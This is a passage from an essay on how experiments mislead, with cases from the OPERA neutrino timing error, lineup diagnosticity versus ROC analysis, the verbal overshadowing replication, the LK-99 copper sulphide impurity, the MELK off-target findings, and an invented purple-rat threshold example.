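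A correction of 73 nanoseconds was too large. It changed the neutrinos' measured arrival from 58 nanoseconds early to about 15 nanoseconds late, which was far too slow for particles so light. Giacomelli recalls a chaotic meeting at which a young colleague remarked, "let us hope that there is not a second error". Within days a group from Strasbourg found that the master clock's oscillator ran fast by 0.124 parts per million. By the end of each 0.6-second count the clock was 74 nanoseconds ahead, so it recorded neutrinos as arriving later than they did and hid part of the fibre's effect. If the fibre fault had been 58 nanoseconds, correcting it would have put the neutrinos at exactly the speed of light, and the team might have stopped looking and missed the clock error.

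The team still had to show that the connector had been loose during data-taking, and not just in December 2011, and it used cosmic rays to do so. LVD, another detector in the same underground laboratory, is about 160 metres from OPERA. The rock is unusually thin in the direction of the town of Teramo, and energetic cosmic-ray particles called muons sometimes arrive almost horizontally from there, crossing OPERA and then LVD. Each detector records the muon's arrival time with its own clock. If OPERA's clock fell behind, the muon would seem to take longer to travel between the detectors.

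In *Determination of a time-shift in the OPERA set-up*, Agafonova, Antonioli and colleagues (2012) found 306 such muons in about 1,200 days of shared data. The table gives the average difference between the two time stamps, corrected for the fast oscillator.

| Period | Muons | LVD time minus OPERA time (ns) |
|---|---|---|
| August–December 2007 | 18 | 577 ± 10 |
| January–April 2008 | 14 | 584 ± 20 |
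| May–August 2008 | 23 | 628 ± 11 |
| September–December 2008 | 25 | 669 ± 11 |
| June–November 2009 | 47 | 669 ± 9 |
| 2010 | 63 | 670 ± 8 |
| 2011 | 107 | 667 ± 5 |
| January–March 2012 | 9 | 567 ± 16 |

The difference rose in the middle of 2008, stayed level for more than three years, and fell again once the connector was tight. All the neutrino data, including the short-pulse rerun, came from the years in between. Agafonova and colleagues put the shift at 73 ± 9 nanoseconds, which matches the fibre measurement almost exactly. That close match depends on counting May to August 2008 as before the fault, although the average difference in those months lies halfway between the two levels. Without those months, there would still be a shift, but of about 92 nanoseconds. The muon data also gave a drift in OPERA's clock of 114 ± 14 nanoseconds per second, in line with the 124 measured directly.

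This comparison could separate the explanations that the rerun could not, because it did not involve CERN's clocks, the neutrino beam or the 730 km distance. A late clock in OPERA would change the muon timings, whereas neutrinos travelling faster than light would not.

ICARUS, another neutrino detector at Gran Sasso with its own timing system, provided a second test. It had detected seven neutrinos from the same short-pulse beam in 2011, and in March 2012 its team reported that all seven had travelled at the speed of light. Those seven were better evidence on this question than OPERA's 15,000 because they did not depend on OPERA's fibre or clock.

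With both faults corrected, Adam and colleagues found that the neutrinos arrived 6.5 nanoseconds earlier than light would have, with uncertainties of 7.4 (statistical) and about 8 (systematic), which is compatible with the speed of light. The same corrections put the 20 neutrinos of the rerun 1.9 nanoseconds late, with an uncertainty of 3.7. In May 2012 CERN provided another short-pulse beam, and OPERA used improved timing equipment. *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector* (Adam, Agafonova and colleagues, 2012) reports that these neutrinos arrived 0.6 nanoseconds early, with a systematic uncertainty of 3. Three other experiments at Gran Sasso also measured neutrino speeds consistent with the speed of light.

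Together, the two faults had shifted the original result by about 51 nanoseconds, at least six times the team's published systematic uncertainty. That uncertainty covered the errors the team knew it might be making. It included only about a nanosecond for the fibre, because two good measurements of the delay had agreed before anything went wrong.

### Police lineups

OPERA's instrument gave wrong readings, but an experimenter can also combine correct readings into a number that measures something other than what its name suggests. Psychologists did this for decades in research on police lineups.

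A lineup shows a witness one suspect among several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent. In a simultaneous lineup the witness sees all the faces together, and in a sequential lineup one at a time. In 2011 Steblay, Dysart and Wells pooled 72 tests of the two formats from 23 laboratories, with 13,143 participants acting as witnesses. They compared the formats by the diagnosticity ratio, which is the hit rate divided by the false-alarm rate. The hit rate is how often witnesses pick the suspect when the suspect is guilty, and the false-alarm rate is how often they do so when the suspect is innocent. The ratio was 7.72 for sequential lineups and 5.78 for simultaneous ones. Researchers concluded that sequential lineups made witnesses more accurate, and by 2013 about a third of American police precincts were using them.

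The diagnosticity ratio is the likelihood ratio from Bayes' rule, so it correctly gives the factor by which a juror should raise the odds of guilt on learning that a witness picked the suspect. But it also depends on how willing witnesses are to pick anyone.

### Accuracy and willingness to choose

Signal detection theory separates a witness's ability to recognize the culprit from their willingness to make an identification. Yang, Burke and Healy (2025), in *A multi-item signal detection theory model for eyewitness identification*, start with the simplest case, in which a witness looks at a single face and decides whether it is the culprit's. The culprit's face feels more familiar on average than an innocent person's, but familiarity varies for both, and the two bell curves overlap. The distance between their averages, in standard deviations, is d′ ("d-prime"), which measures how well the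 witness can tell guilty from innocent. The witness says yes when the familiarity exceeds some level, called the criterion. A tendency to set the criterion high or low is a response bias. A high criterion makes a witness reluctant to accuse anyone but doesn't improve their memory.

Suppose d′ is 1.5 and familiarity is measured in standard deviations from the midpoint between the two averages, so innocent faces average −0.75 and guilty ones +0.75. With the criterion at 0, the witness says yes to any face whose familiarity is above 0, which includes 77% of guilty faces and 23% of innocent ones. The table shows what happens when only the criterion moves.

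| Criterion | Hits | False alarms | Hits ÷ false alarms | Hits − false alarms | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 96% | 60% | 1.6 | 36 points | 68% |
| 0 | 77% | 23% | 3.4 | 55 points | 77% |
| 1 | 40% | 4% | 10 | 36 points | 68% |

(The last column assumes that half of the suspects are guilty.) Between the second row and the third, the diagnosticity ratio rises from 3.4 to 10, although the witness's memory has not changed. Someone who scored the same two rows by the percentage of correct answers would conclude the opposite, that the cautious witness is less accurate. Both differences would appear in nearly every large replication, and a bigger sample would only make them more statistically significant.

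A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the criterion moves from very strict to very lenient. Points with the same d′ lie on the same arched curve, as all three rows of the table do. A higher d′ gives a curve further above the diagonal, where the hit and false-alarm rates are equal and the witness is guessing. To draw the curve from real data, researchers ask witnesses how confident they are. Counting only the most confident identifications gives a point for a strict criterion, and adding less confident ones gives points for more lenient criteria.

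The diagnosticity ratio does not measure accuracy, because it changes with how cautious witnesses are even when their memories are equally good. If it stayed the same, their ROC would be a straight line from the origin, but the ROCs that researchers have drawn from lineup data are curved. Researchers therefore could not tell from the 2011 comparison whether sequential lineups helped witnesses recognise the culprit or just made them less willing to choose.

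### The dispute over lineups since 2012

Mickes, Flowe and Wixted published the first ROC comparison of simultaneous and sequential lineups in 2012, and it unexpectedly favoured simultaneous lineups. By 2014, four large studies with a total of 5,411 participants had found no advantage for the sequential format and some evidence of a disadvantage. *Policy Regarding the Sequential Lineup Is Not Informed by Probative Value* concludes that switching to sequential lineups makes witnesses more cautious and makes it harder for them to tell the innocent from the guilty. Other ROC studies found the formats equally good, according to *Measuring lineup fairness from eyewitness identification data*.

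Gary Wells, who co-wrote the 2011 comparison, and his colleagues replied that ROC curves do not suit lineups. Signal detection theory was built for tasks with two possible answers, but a witness at a lineup can pick the suspect, a filler or nobody. The usual lineup ROC plots only the suspect identifications. James Lampinen made a similar objection. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, such a curve leaves out so much of what witnesses do that it may not reflect how well they can tell guilty suspects from innocent ones.

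The objection has some force, because laboratory sequential lineups often end as soon as the witness picks a face, which may be a filler shown before the culprit. *ROC curve analyses of eyewitness identification decisions* includes simulated curves for this procedure and for simultaneous lineups, with d′ set at 1.5 in both. A calculation for one criterion shows the size of the effect. The example has six faces in random order and a criterion one standard deviation above the average familiarity of an innocent face. The sequential witness picks the first face that passes the criterion, while the simultaneous witness picks the most familiar face if it passes. The witness picks an innocent suspect 11% of the time in both formats, but picks a guilty one 56% of the time in the simultaneous lineup and 47% of the time in the sequential one.

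A lower ROC curve can therefore come from the stopping rule alone, with no difference in memory. This hardly matters to a police chief, since a format that produces fewer correct identifications without preventing false ones is worse whatever the reason. But it matters to a psychologist who wants to conclude that people judge faces better side by side, because the curve can show which format works better without showing why.

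The newest evidence comes from *Suspect identification accuracy from lineups, in the lab and in the field* (Wixted and Mickes, 2025), which compares two studies that avoided the stopping rule by always showing witnesses every face. One used 348 real lineups run by the Houston police. Nobody knew for certain which of those suspects were guilty, so the researchers estimated d′ by fitting a model to the pattern of choices. It was 2.93 for simultaneous lineups and 2.03 for sequential ones. The other study was a laboratory experiment by Ayala and colleagues with 6,230 participants, where d′ was 1.96 for simultaneous lineups and 1.69 for sequential ones.

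| Witness's choice in the laboratory study | Simultaneous | Sequential |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty suspect present: picked the suspect | 64% | 56% |
| Guilty suspect present: picked a filler | 15% | 19% |
| Guilty suspect present: picked nobody | 20% | 25% |
| Guilty suspect absent: picked somebody | 40% | 42% |

The two formats can be compared from this table without a ROC curve. If one in six of the wrong choices in the last row would have been of an innocent suspect, the false-alarm rate was about 7% in both formats, so greater caution cannot explain why sequential witnesses picked the guilty suspect less often. Even the diagnosticity ratio favours simultaneous lineups here, by about 9.5 to 7.9. Including the fillers, as Wells and his colleagues wanted, does not favour the sequential format either, because sequential witnesses picked them more often.

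Wixted and Mickes are leading advocates of the ROC approach, so they are not neutral. They acknowledge that laboratory studies do not always find a difference, but say that every significant difference in discriminability has favoured simultaneous lineups. Yang and colleagues, who published a month earlier, describe the question of measurement as open. Newer ROC curves include fillers and rejections, but researchers disagree about whether these curves show how well witnesses can tell guilty from innocent suspects or how well investigators can use witnesses' responses. As of 2025, the claim that sequential lineups make witnesses more accurate has lost its main support. The evidence is better for simultaneous lineups, but researchers still dispute the size of their advantage and the reason for it.

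A similar dispute arose in research on reasoning. People asked whether a conclusion follows logically from its premises accept believable conclusions far more readily than unbelievable ones, whether or not the argument is valid. In one set of structurally identical invalid arguments, they accepted about 70% of the believable conclusions and 10% of the unbelievable ones. The gap between their acceptance of valid and invalid arguments is also wider when the conclusion is unbelievable. Experimenters replicated this pattern for about thirty years and took it to mean that people reason better about conclusions they doubt. But this gap is a hit rate minus a false-alarm rate, and in the worked example it grows from 36 to 55 points when only the criterion changes, from −1 to 0. In 2010 Dube, Rotello and Heit collected confidence ratings, found curved ROCs, and concluded that believability changed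 people's willingness to say "valid" but not how well they reasoned. Klauer and Kellen replied in 2011 that the curvature might come from how people use a confidence scale. On their account, a reasoner either detects that an argument is valid or guesses, which would give a straight ROC for yes-or-no answers but could still give a curved one for confidence ratings. If they are right, curved ROCs from ratings alone cannot show that the older analyses were wrong, and choosing between the two accounts requires further assumptions about how people turn a judgement into a rating.

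### One video, 31 laboratories

A measure with neither fault can still be too narrow for the name researchers give the result. In 1990 Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed people a video of a bank robbery. Some then wrote a description of the robber, while others did an unrelated task. Those who had described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup later. The researchers called this "verbal overshadowing", reflecting the idea that putting a face into words interferes with the visual memory of it.

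In 2014 a group of 31 laboratories published a replication with a plan fixed in advance. In the first round, participants who described the robber were 4 percentage points less likely to identify him than those who did not. The organisers then noticed that participants had written the description straight after the video, instead of 20 minutes later as in the original experiment. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the experiment with the original timing, the difference was 16 points. With more than 4,000 participants across the two rounds, the replication was among the strongest tests in psychology of whether an original procedure gives the original kind of result.

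However, every laboratory used the same video. The psychologist Tal Yarkoni used this replication as an example in *The Generalizability Crisis* (2022). He objects that "verbal overshadowing" refers to descriptions and faces in general, while the data concern one robber in one film. Perhaps the robber's face was unusually hard to put into words, or the other faces in the lineup happened to fit what participants typically wrote about him. The analysis treated only the participants as a sample from a larger population, so the uncertainty estimate covered people who had not taken part but not other videos.

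A calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose the true effect differs from one video to another with a variance of τ², and an experiment uses k videos and n participants. The squared uncertainty about the average effect over all videos is then roughly

τ² / k + σ² / n

where σ² / n is the familiar part that shrinks as more people take part. With a single video, k is 1 and the first term stays at its full size however many laboratories join in, much as the squared bias did for the faulty scale.

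Suppose an experiment has 2,000 participants, half of whom write a description, and finds an effect of 16 points. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of about 12 to 20 points, which is correct for the one video used. If the effect varies between videos with a standard deviation of 10 points, the interval for videos in general runs from about −4 to 36, which includes zero. Spreading the same 2,000 people over ten videos would narrow it to about 8 to 24. The standard deviation of 10 points is invented, and an experiment with one video can't be used to estimate the real figure. But it would be surprising if the choice of face made no difference, given that moving one task by 20 minutes changed the effect from 4 points to 16.

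Blaming the replicators for this would be unfair. They wanted to know whether a famous result would recur, and if they had changed the video and the result had not recurred, they could not have interpreted the failure. Feest raises this difficulty about varied replications. Yarkoni's criticism applies to generalizing from their result to a claim about memory, which the original experimenters did first.

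The replication also had the problem of the lineup studies. The robber was in every lineup, so the laboratories could measure hits but not how often witnesses would pick someone when the robber was absent. Describing a face might damage the memory of it, or it might make people more aware of how little they remember and so more reluctant to choose. In the worked example, greater caution cut the hit rate from 77% to 40% without any loss of memory, and it made each identification stronger evidence of guilt. Mickes and Wixted have argued that this could be true of real witnesses who describe a culprit first, in which case a court should give their identifications more weight, not less. To test this, the laboratories would have needed some lineups without the robber.

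## Treatments and samples that contain an unnoticed cause

An experimenter can measure a real effect accurately and still name the wrong cause, because the treatment has an unintended second effect or the sample contains a second substance. This happened in 2023 with a supposed room-temperature superconductor, and for more than a decade with an enzyme that cancer cells were thought to need to survive.

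### What counts as an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward defines causes by what would happen under an intervention. A factor X causes an outcome Y if, in at least some circumstances, an intervention that changed X would also change Y. Woodward requires four things of an intervention:

1. It changes X.
2. It takes control of X, so that X no longer depends on whatever normally sets it.
3. It affects Y only through X, and by no other route.
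4. It does not go together with some other cause of Y. A doctor who gives a new drug only to the healthier patients breaks this condition.

Experimenters can check the first condition directly, for example by measuring how much of a protein is left after a treatment meant to remove it. The third condition is much harder to check because it concerns everything else the treatment does. Philosophers call an intervention that violates it "fat-handed", like a thick finger that presses two keys at once. Asking Clever Hans a question was fat-handed because a new question also changed how long the questioner stayed bent over.

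Randomisation does not solve this problem. Assigning patients to a drug by coin toss addresses the fourth condition, because healthier patients are then as likely to get the placebo as the drug. But if every pill of the drug contains an active contaminant, the patients assigned to the drug also get the contaminant, and the trial cannot separate the two effects.

### LK-99

A superconductor carries current with no resistance and expels magnetic fields. In 2023 the best superconductors at ordinary pressure worked only below about 135 K, or −138 °C. That July, Lee and colleagues in South Korea announced that a material called LK-99, a lead phosphate with some of its lead replaced by copper, was a superconductor up to about 400 K, or 127 °C. Their evidence included a video of a sample partly floating above a magnet. They also reported that magnetic fields strongly repelled the material and that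 this repulsion changed abruptly near 400 K. In their measurements, the material's resistance dropped sharply as it cooled past about the same temperature, and the voltage across it jumped when they raised the current.

LK-99 is made by heating a compound of lead, sulphur and oxygen with copper phosphide. Some of the copper and sulphur form copper sulphide (Cu₂S), and x-ray measurements showed this impurity in the Korean team's own material. Copper sulphide changes its crystal structure near 400 K. In *First order transition in Pb10-xCux(PO4)6O (0.9&lt;x&lt;1.1) containing Cu2S*, Zhu, Wu and colleagues (2023) measured how this change affects its resistivity (resistance corrected for the size and shape of the sample). As pure copper sulphide cooled from 385.6 K to 381.5 K, its resistivity fell from 13.7 to 0.006 ohm-centimetres, a more than two-thousandfold drop that looks like a fall to zero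 on a graph that starts at 13.7.

The resistance of an impure sample should therefore drop sharply whether LK-99 is a superconductor or merely contains copper sulphide, so researchers cannot tell which by repeating the recipe.

Habamahoro, Bontke and colleagues (2023) at the University of Houston set out to separate the two explanations in *Replication and study of anomalies in LK-99*. They made two samples, S1 and S2, by closely following the Korean recipe with different proportions of the ingredients. For a third, S3, they produced the lead phosphate first and then mixed in copper metal, so that no sulphur was used while copper was present. X-rays showed the same main compound in all three, with copper sulphide in S1 and S2 but not in S3. The fourth sample was a pellet of pure copper sulphide.

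| | S1 | S2 | S3 | Pure copper sulphide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main LK-99 compound | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Copper sulphide | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Abrupt magnetic change near 380 K | Yes | – | No | Yes |
| Abrupt change in resistance below 400 K | Yes | Yes, reversed | No | Yes |
| Voltage jump as the current rises | Yes | – | No | Yes |

(Habamahoro and colleagues say that S2 reproduced the anomalies too, but they give separate results only for its resistance, which rose on cooling where that of S1 fell. They suggest that a difference in preparation explains this.)

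The last two columns show that the anomalies appeared in pure copper sulphide and not in S3, as expected if the impurity caused them. If the LK-99 compound were a superconductor, the reverse should have happened. S3 was also an excellent insulator, with a resistivity above 10¹¹ ohm-centimetres at room temperature. A material that superconducts up to 400 K would have zero resistivity at room temperature.

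The group also found a cause for the voltage jumps. Too much current destroys superconductivity, and Lee and colleagues had interpreted a sudden rise in voltage as the point where this happened. But current also heats a sample. Habamahoro and colleagues attached a thermometer to S1 and found that it warmed as the current increased, until the resistance rose sharply. The thermometer then read only about 328 K, well below the temperature at which copper sulphide changes structure. They attribute the gap to a delay between the sample and the sensor, but the gap is large for that explanation, so the identical jump in pure copper sulphide is better evidence.

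S3 was an imperfect test, because the new route may have changed more than the copper sulphide. A believer in LK-99 could object that the copper had never entered the crystal properly, so S3 was the wrong material. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *The characteristics of LK-99 by Cu2S removal using ammonia solution*, avoided this objection by removing the impurity from samples they had already made. They followed the Korean recipe, measured the samples, and soaked them in ammonia solution for three hours. The solution turned blue with dissolved copper, and the x-ray signal of copper sulphide disappeared. Before the soaking, the resistivity of one sample jumped from 0.1 to 0.4 ohm-centimetres as it cooled past 380 K. The jump disappeared after the soaking, as it did in a second sample.

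Apart from removing the jump, the ammonia hardly changed the resistivity, so these cleaned samples conducted at least a hundred billion times better than S3. The two are very unlikely to be the same pure substance. Perhaps the Taiwanese samples still contained some other conducting material, or perhaps S3 really did lack something. Neither behaved like a superconductor, and neither showed the anomaly without copper sulphide.

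The impurity explains only part of the original announcement. The reported repulsion by magnetic fields was stronger than a perfect superconductor's, which is physically impossible, so that figure must have been a mistake. The Houston group could not reproduce the floating. They point out that one end of the sample in the video stayed on the magnet, and that a superconductor would not behave that way. Timokhin, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesis and characterisation of LK-99*, found a few tiny pieces in their own material that flipped or stood up when a magnet moved underneath. Those pieces contained iron, despite the group's efforts to keep it out. Lee and colleagues had treated several observations as mutually supporting signs of superconductivity, but they probably had different causes.

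Other attempts to reproduce LK-99 gave mixed results. Timokhin and colleagues counted more than three dozen papers within three weeks, most of them theoretical. Among the experimenters, one group found a semiconductor that showed no sign of floating. Another saw flakes half-float but also found ordinary magnetism in them. A third claimed zero resistance below about 100 K, but its equipment was too noisy to distinguish zero from the resistance of a metal. Timokhin and colleagues saw a drop in resistance at 380 to 390 K in some of their own samples. They attribute the differences to uneven material and an imprecise recipe. When Zhu and colleagues prepared one ingredient in air for one batch and in a vacuum for another, one sample was about 5% copper sulphide and the other about 70%. A laboratory that saw no drop in resistance may therefore have made LK-99 with less copper sulphide in it.

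Zhu and colleagues also proposed a test that Lee and colleagues could have run on their original samples. Copper sulphide changes structure at a temperature about 13 degrees higher when warming than when cooling. A superconducting transition should not show such a gap, so measuring the resistance during both warming and cooling would have helped tell the two apart.

### MELK

MELK (maternal embryonic leucine zipper kinase) is an enzyme that cells make mainly when they divide. Many tumours contain a lot of it, and patients whose tumours contain the most tend to die soonest. More than a dozen papers reported that cancer cells stopped multiplying when researchers suppressed MELK, and by 2017 companies had started four clinical trials of OTS167, a drug meant to block it.

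Most of this evidence came from two tools, RNA interference and inhibitors. In RNA interference, researchers give a cell a short piece of RNA that matches part of a gene's messenger RNA, the working copy from which the cell builds the protein. The cell then destroys the messenger RNA and makes less of the protein. An inhibitor is a small molecule that blocks the enzyme's active site. Both tools can have off-target effects. The short RNA may also suppress other genes whose messenger RNAs resemble the intended one. An inhibitor of MELK may also block other kinases, the large family of enzymes to which MELK belongs, because their active sites are similar.

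Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017), in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*, expected to learn how the loss of MELK harms tumours. They used CRISPR, in which a guide RNA directs an enzyme to cut DNA at a chosen place, and the cell often garbles the gene when it repairs the cut. They put each of seven guides against MELK into two lines of breast cancer cells and one of melanoma cells. Three control guides targeted a stretch of DNA that cells can do without. Over 15 days they found no difference in growth. The melanoma cells doubled in number every 16.9 hours on average with the control guides and every 16.8 hours with the MELK guides.

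A result like this could also mean that the guides had failed or that the test could not detect slower growth. Lin and colleagues ruled out the first possibility by sequencing the DNA, where the typical sample had errors in about 80% of its copies of the gene, and by confirming that the protein was gone. To check the second, they gave a guide to only some of the cells in a dish, along with a gene that made those cells glow green. If the guide disabled something essential, the other cells would outgrow the green ones, and the green share would shrink. In seven breast cancer lines, the positive controls, which were guides against two genes that cells need to copy their DNA, cut the green share 5-fold to 100-fold. The harmless guides typically cut it 1.2-fold to 2-fold, and no MELK guide cut it more than 2.5-fold. The results were the same in six lines from other cancers.

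Lin and colleagues then tested the drug, OTS167, on cells without MELK. In one breast cancer line, it halved the growth of control cells at an average concentration of 10 nanomolar and that of MELK-mutant cells at 11 nanomolar. The mutant cells had no MELK for the drug to act on, so it must have slowed their growth in another way. OTS167 also left 13 to 60% of cells, depending on the dose, with more than one nucleus because they had failed to finish dividing, whereas untreated cells without MELK divided normally. Lin and colleagues allow that OTS167 may block several kinases, possibly including MELK, but its ability to stop cell growth was not evidence that cells need MELK.

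### Why two methods agreed

RNA interference and inhibitors could go wrong for unrelated reasons and still give the same result in this case, because the outcome was slower growth, which almost any serious damage to a cell will produce. Researchers had reason to trust the matching results, since the two methods work so differently that they seem unlikely to share a fault.

As an invented example, suppose that each method slows growth 90% of the time if cells need MELK, and 50% of the time, through off-target effects, if they do not. Two independent positive results then multiply the odds that cells need MELK by (0.9 / 0.5)², or about 3. If off-target effects slowed growth only 5% of the time, the same two results would multiply the odds by 324. Agreement between methods is therefore weak evidence when both often give false positives.

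Testing several different RNAs against the same gene is a weaker safeguard than it appears, because the RNAs can share an off-target effect. Lin and colleagues describe an earlier search for genes whose suppression lets cells skip a checkpoint in cell division. All 34 of the top-ranked RNAs lowered the level of one protein, Mad2, which none of them was meant to affect.

The usual check that an RNA has hit its target could also mislead. Cells make little MELK when they are not dividing, so any treatment that stops them early in the cycle lowers MELK levels. An RNA that stopped division by accident would therefore have appeared to work as intended. Giuliano, Lin and colleagues (2018) give a similar explanation for the link with patients' survival in *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity but is not required*. High MELK predicted a worse outcome in 14 of 15 groups of breast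 cancer patients, but in only 2 of 15 once they accounted for how fast the tumour cells were dividing.

The most direct evidence against the RNAs comes from Huang, Seo and colleagues (2017), in *MELK is not necessary for the proliferation of basal-like breast cancer cells*. Several of them had worked on an influential 2014 paper that identified MELK as essential in an aggressive form of breast cancer. They repeated the earlier experiments with the same RNAs and replicated the result: the cells grew more slowly. But the RNAs slowed growth almost as much in cells from which the researchers had already deleted the MELK gene, so MELK could not have been the reason in those cells.

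Huang and colleagues also compared OTS167 with HTH-01-091, a more selective inhibitor they had developed. At 1 micromolar, OTS167 blocked more than 90% of the activity of two thirds of the kinases in a panel of about 140, while HTH-01-091 did so for 4%. OTS167 was about 20 times as potent as HTH-01-091 against MELK in a test tube, but almost 300 times as potent against one breast cancer line, where it halved growth at 0.014 micromolar and HTH-01-091 did so at 4 micromolar. If both drugs slowed growth by blocking MELK, one would expect these two ratios to be closer.

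### Objections to the MELK result

Growing a line of cells from a single mutant takes weeks, and in that time the cells might adapt to the loss of a gene, for instance by relying on another one. Lin and colleagues designed the competition test partly to avoid this problem. They began measuring within days and did not select or expand the mutants first. Huang and colleagues attached a tag to MELK so that adding a chemical would trigger its destruction. Most of the protein disappeared within four hours, and the cells still grew normally over nine days. When they made new lines from single cells after using CRISPR, 6 of 10 had no MELK. If cells needed a rare adaptation to survive without it, far fewer of these lines should have grown.

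Giuliano and colleagues answered the same objection by testing the selective inhibitor on cells with and without the MELK gene. An effect that depends on MELK should appear only in cells that have it, while an off-target effect should appear in both kinds. At 1 micromolar, the inhibitor made the cells with MELK destroy nearly all of it, but neither kind grew any worse. Above about 5 micromolar, the inhibitor harmed both kinds equally, which means the harm was off-target.

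Another objection is that deleting a gene differs from suppressing it. Drugs and RNA interference usually leave the enzyme partly active, and partial loss may have effects that complete loss does not. Huang and colleagues therefore lowered MELK with a version of CRISPR that blocks a gene from being read but doesn't cut it. Five guides reduced the protein about as much as RNA interference had, and none of them slowed growth.

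One experiment from 2014 is harder to dismiss. The researchers had slowed growth with an RNA against MELK, then restored growth by adding a version of the gene that the RNA could not recognise. If the RNA slowed growth only by acting on other genes, adding MELK should not have helped. Huang and colleagues suggest that the RNA also suppresses a second gene, which cells need only when they lack MELK. That would explain why adding MELK restored growth and why the RNA harmed cells without MELK, but they did not test it.

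In *Correction* (2018), a note on their 2014 paper, Wang, Li and colleagues acknowledge that their RNAs had substantial off-target effects. They stand by the claim that MELK matters, but say that how much it matters depends on how crowded the cells are. They used breast cancer cells and guides from the group that had challenged them. Mutating MELK made no difference with 25,000 cells in a well, as that group had found, but with 250, cells without MELK grew poorly.

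Under Woodward's definition, this would still make MELK a cause of growth, because a cause only has to make a difference in some circumstances, so tests in crowded dishes cannot refute the claim. But a month earlier, Giuliano and colleagues had published tests at low density. MELK-free versions of four cancer cell lines, including the line Wang and colleagues used, formed colonies as well as the controls did. Giuliano and colleagues also injected breast cancer cells into mice, and tumours grew after 23 of 34 injections of cells without MELK and 24 of 34 injections of cells with it.

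Wang and colleagues object that lines grown from single mutant cells have already been selected for the ability to live without MELK. This objection does not apply to another experiment, in which Giuliano and colleagues gave the selective inhibitor to sparsely seeded control cells that had always had MELK. Those cells also grew normally. The test was indirect, because nobody had a reliable way to measure MELK's activity inside a cell, so they inferred that the drug was working from the disappearance of the protein. The two groups got different results from the same cell line at low density, and nobody has fully explained why.

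In their review *The role of MELK in cancer*, Jangir, Patidar and colleagues (2026) say that the need for MELK depends on context and is still poorly understood. Some newer work concerns the spread of tumours rather than their growth. *Maternal Embryonic Leucine Zipper Kinase is Associated with Metastasis* (2023) reports that deleting the gene reduced the spread of breast cancer to the lungs in mice, a result that would be compatible with everything Lin and colleagues found. But *MELK as a Mediator of Stemness and Metastasis* (2025) again relies partly on RNA interference and OTS167, and treats their agreement as evidence about MELK. It also reports that cells with extra MELK spread more in living animals, in an experiment that used neither tool.

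There is strong evidence that many kinds of cancer cell can multiply without MELK under ordinary laboratory conditions. MELK may still play a role in sparse cultures or in metastasis, but that claim is much narrower than the one that led to the clinical trials.

### Ten more drugs

In *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019) examined ten more drugs, aimed at six proteins, to see whether OTS167 was an isolated case. According to Medindia, more than 180 publications had reported that these proteins were important for cancer cell survival, and at least 29 clinical trials with over 1,000 patients had used the drugs. As with MELK, most of the earlier evidence came from RNA interference and inhibitors.

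Cancer cells multiplied without any of the six proteins, and all ten drugs killed cells that lacked the drug's intended target. One of them, PAC-1, supposedly kills by switching on caspase-3, an enzyme that helps a cell dismantle itself. The Hospitalist reports that PAC-1 worked just as well on cells that had no caspase-3, and that it was in three clinical trials at the time.

Removing a drug's supposed target can show that an explanation is wrong, but it does not reveal the right one. For one drug, OTS964, Lin and colleagues also found the actual target. The drug's developer had designed it to block a kinase called PBK. Fierce Biotech's *Many cancer drugs' targets are misidentified, study finds* describes how the researchers exposed colorectal cancer cells to a dose that killed nearly all of them, then studied the few that survived. The survivors had mutations in the gene for a different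 kinase, CDK11. If a change in one protein protects cells from a drug, the drug probably kills by acting on that protein. The researchers confirmed that OTS964 is a potent inhibitor of CDK11 and found that several types of cancer cell need CDK11 to grow.

OTS964 killed cancer cells as reliably as its developers had said, and it may yet be useful. But a doctor who chose trial patients by the amount of PBK in their tumours would have been using the wrong protein, and a chemist who improved the drug's fit to PBK might have made it worse at killing cancer cells. CDK11 remained understudied, although a drug against it already existed.

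Lin and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind contribute to the high failure rate of cancer drugs, 97% of which are never approved in the United States for the use being tested. That is plausible, but their study cannot show how much these errors contribute. Its ten drugs, aimed at six proteins, were not a random sample, and a drug credited with the wrong target may still help patients. The study also used long-established cell lines, which may not behave like tumours in the body.

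## Perturbations and thresholds

An experimenter can change exactly one part of a system, with no side effects or impurities, and still credit the outcome to the wrong cause. One reason is that many outcomes depend on a threshold, a level some quantity must cross before anything visible changes. John Wentworth's essay *When Observation Beats Experiment* gives an imaginary example involving a laboratory strain of purple rats.

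### The purple rats

Some researchers suspect that a chemical, X, makes their rats purple. They genetically modify the purple rats to make much less X, and the colour disappears. They modify ordinary rats to make more X, and those rats turn purple. The first experiment tests necessity, or whether the outcome disappears without X. The second tests sufficiency, or whether adding X is enough to produce the outcome. X passes both tests, so it seems to be the cause of the colour.

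Wentworth then adds that a rat is purple if it has enough of a certain pigment, which forms when X reacts with another chemical, Y. A high level of pigment can come from a lot of X or a lot of Y. The essay contains no figures, but invented ones can show how the tests go wrong. Suppose the amount of pigment is X × Y, in arbitrary units, and a rat is purple when it has more than 500. Strain A makes ten times the ordinary amount of X, and strain B makes ten times the ordinary amount of Y.

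| | Ordinary rats | Strain A | Strain B |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Pigment (purple above 500) | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Pigment after cutting X to 1 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Pigment after raising X to 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Pigment after cutting X by 40% | 60 | 600 | 600 |

Cutting X to 1 removes the purple in both strains, and raising X to 100 turns ordinary rats purple. X therefore passes both tests whichever strain the researchers have. Yet strain B is purple because of Y, and has no more X than ordinary rats do. Since the results are the same for either strain, the likelihood ratio between "high X" and "high Y" is 1, and repeating the experiments won't distinguish the two explanations.

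Y would pass the same tests. Cutting Y to 1 leaves strain A with 100 units of pigment and strain B with 10, and raising Y to 100 turns ordinary rats purple. A laboratory that studied only X and another that studied only Y could each claim to have found the cause of the same strain's colour. Each could then replicate the other's experiments without finding a mistake.

The necessity test misleads because it lowers X to 1 unit, a tenth of its ordinary level. It correctly shows that these rats cannot be purple with almost no X. But the researchers wanted to know why their rats differ from ordinary rats, which have 10 units of X.

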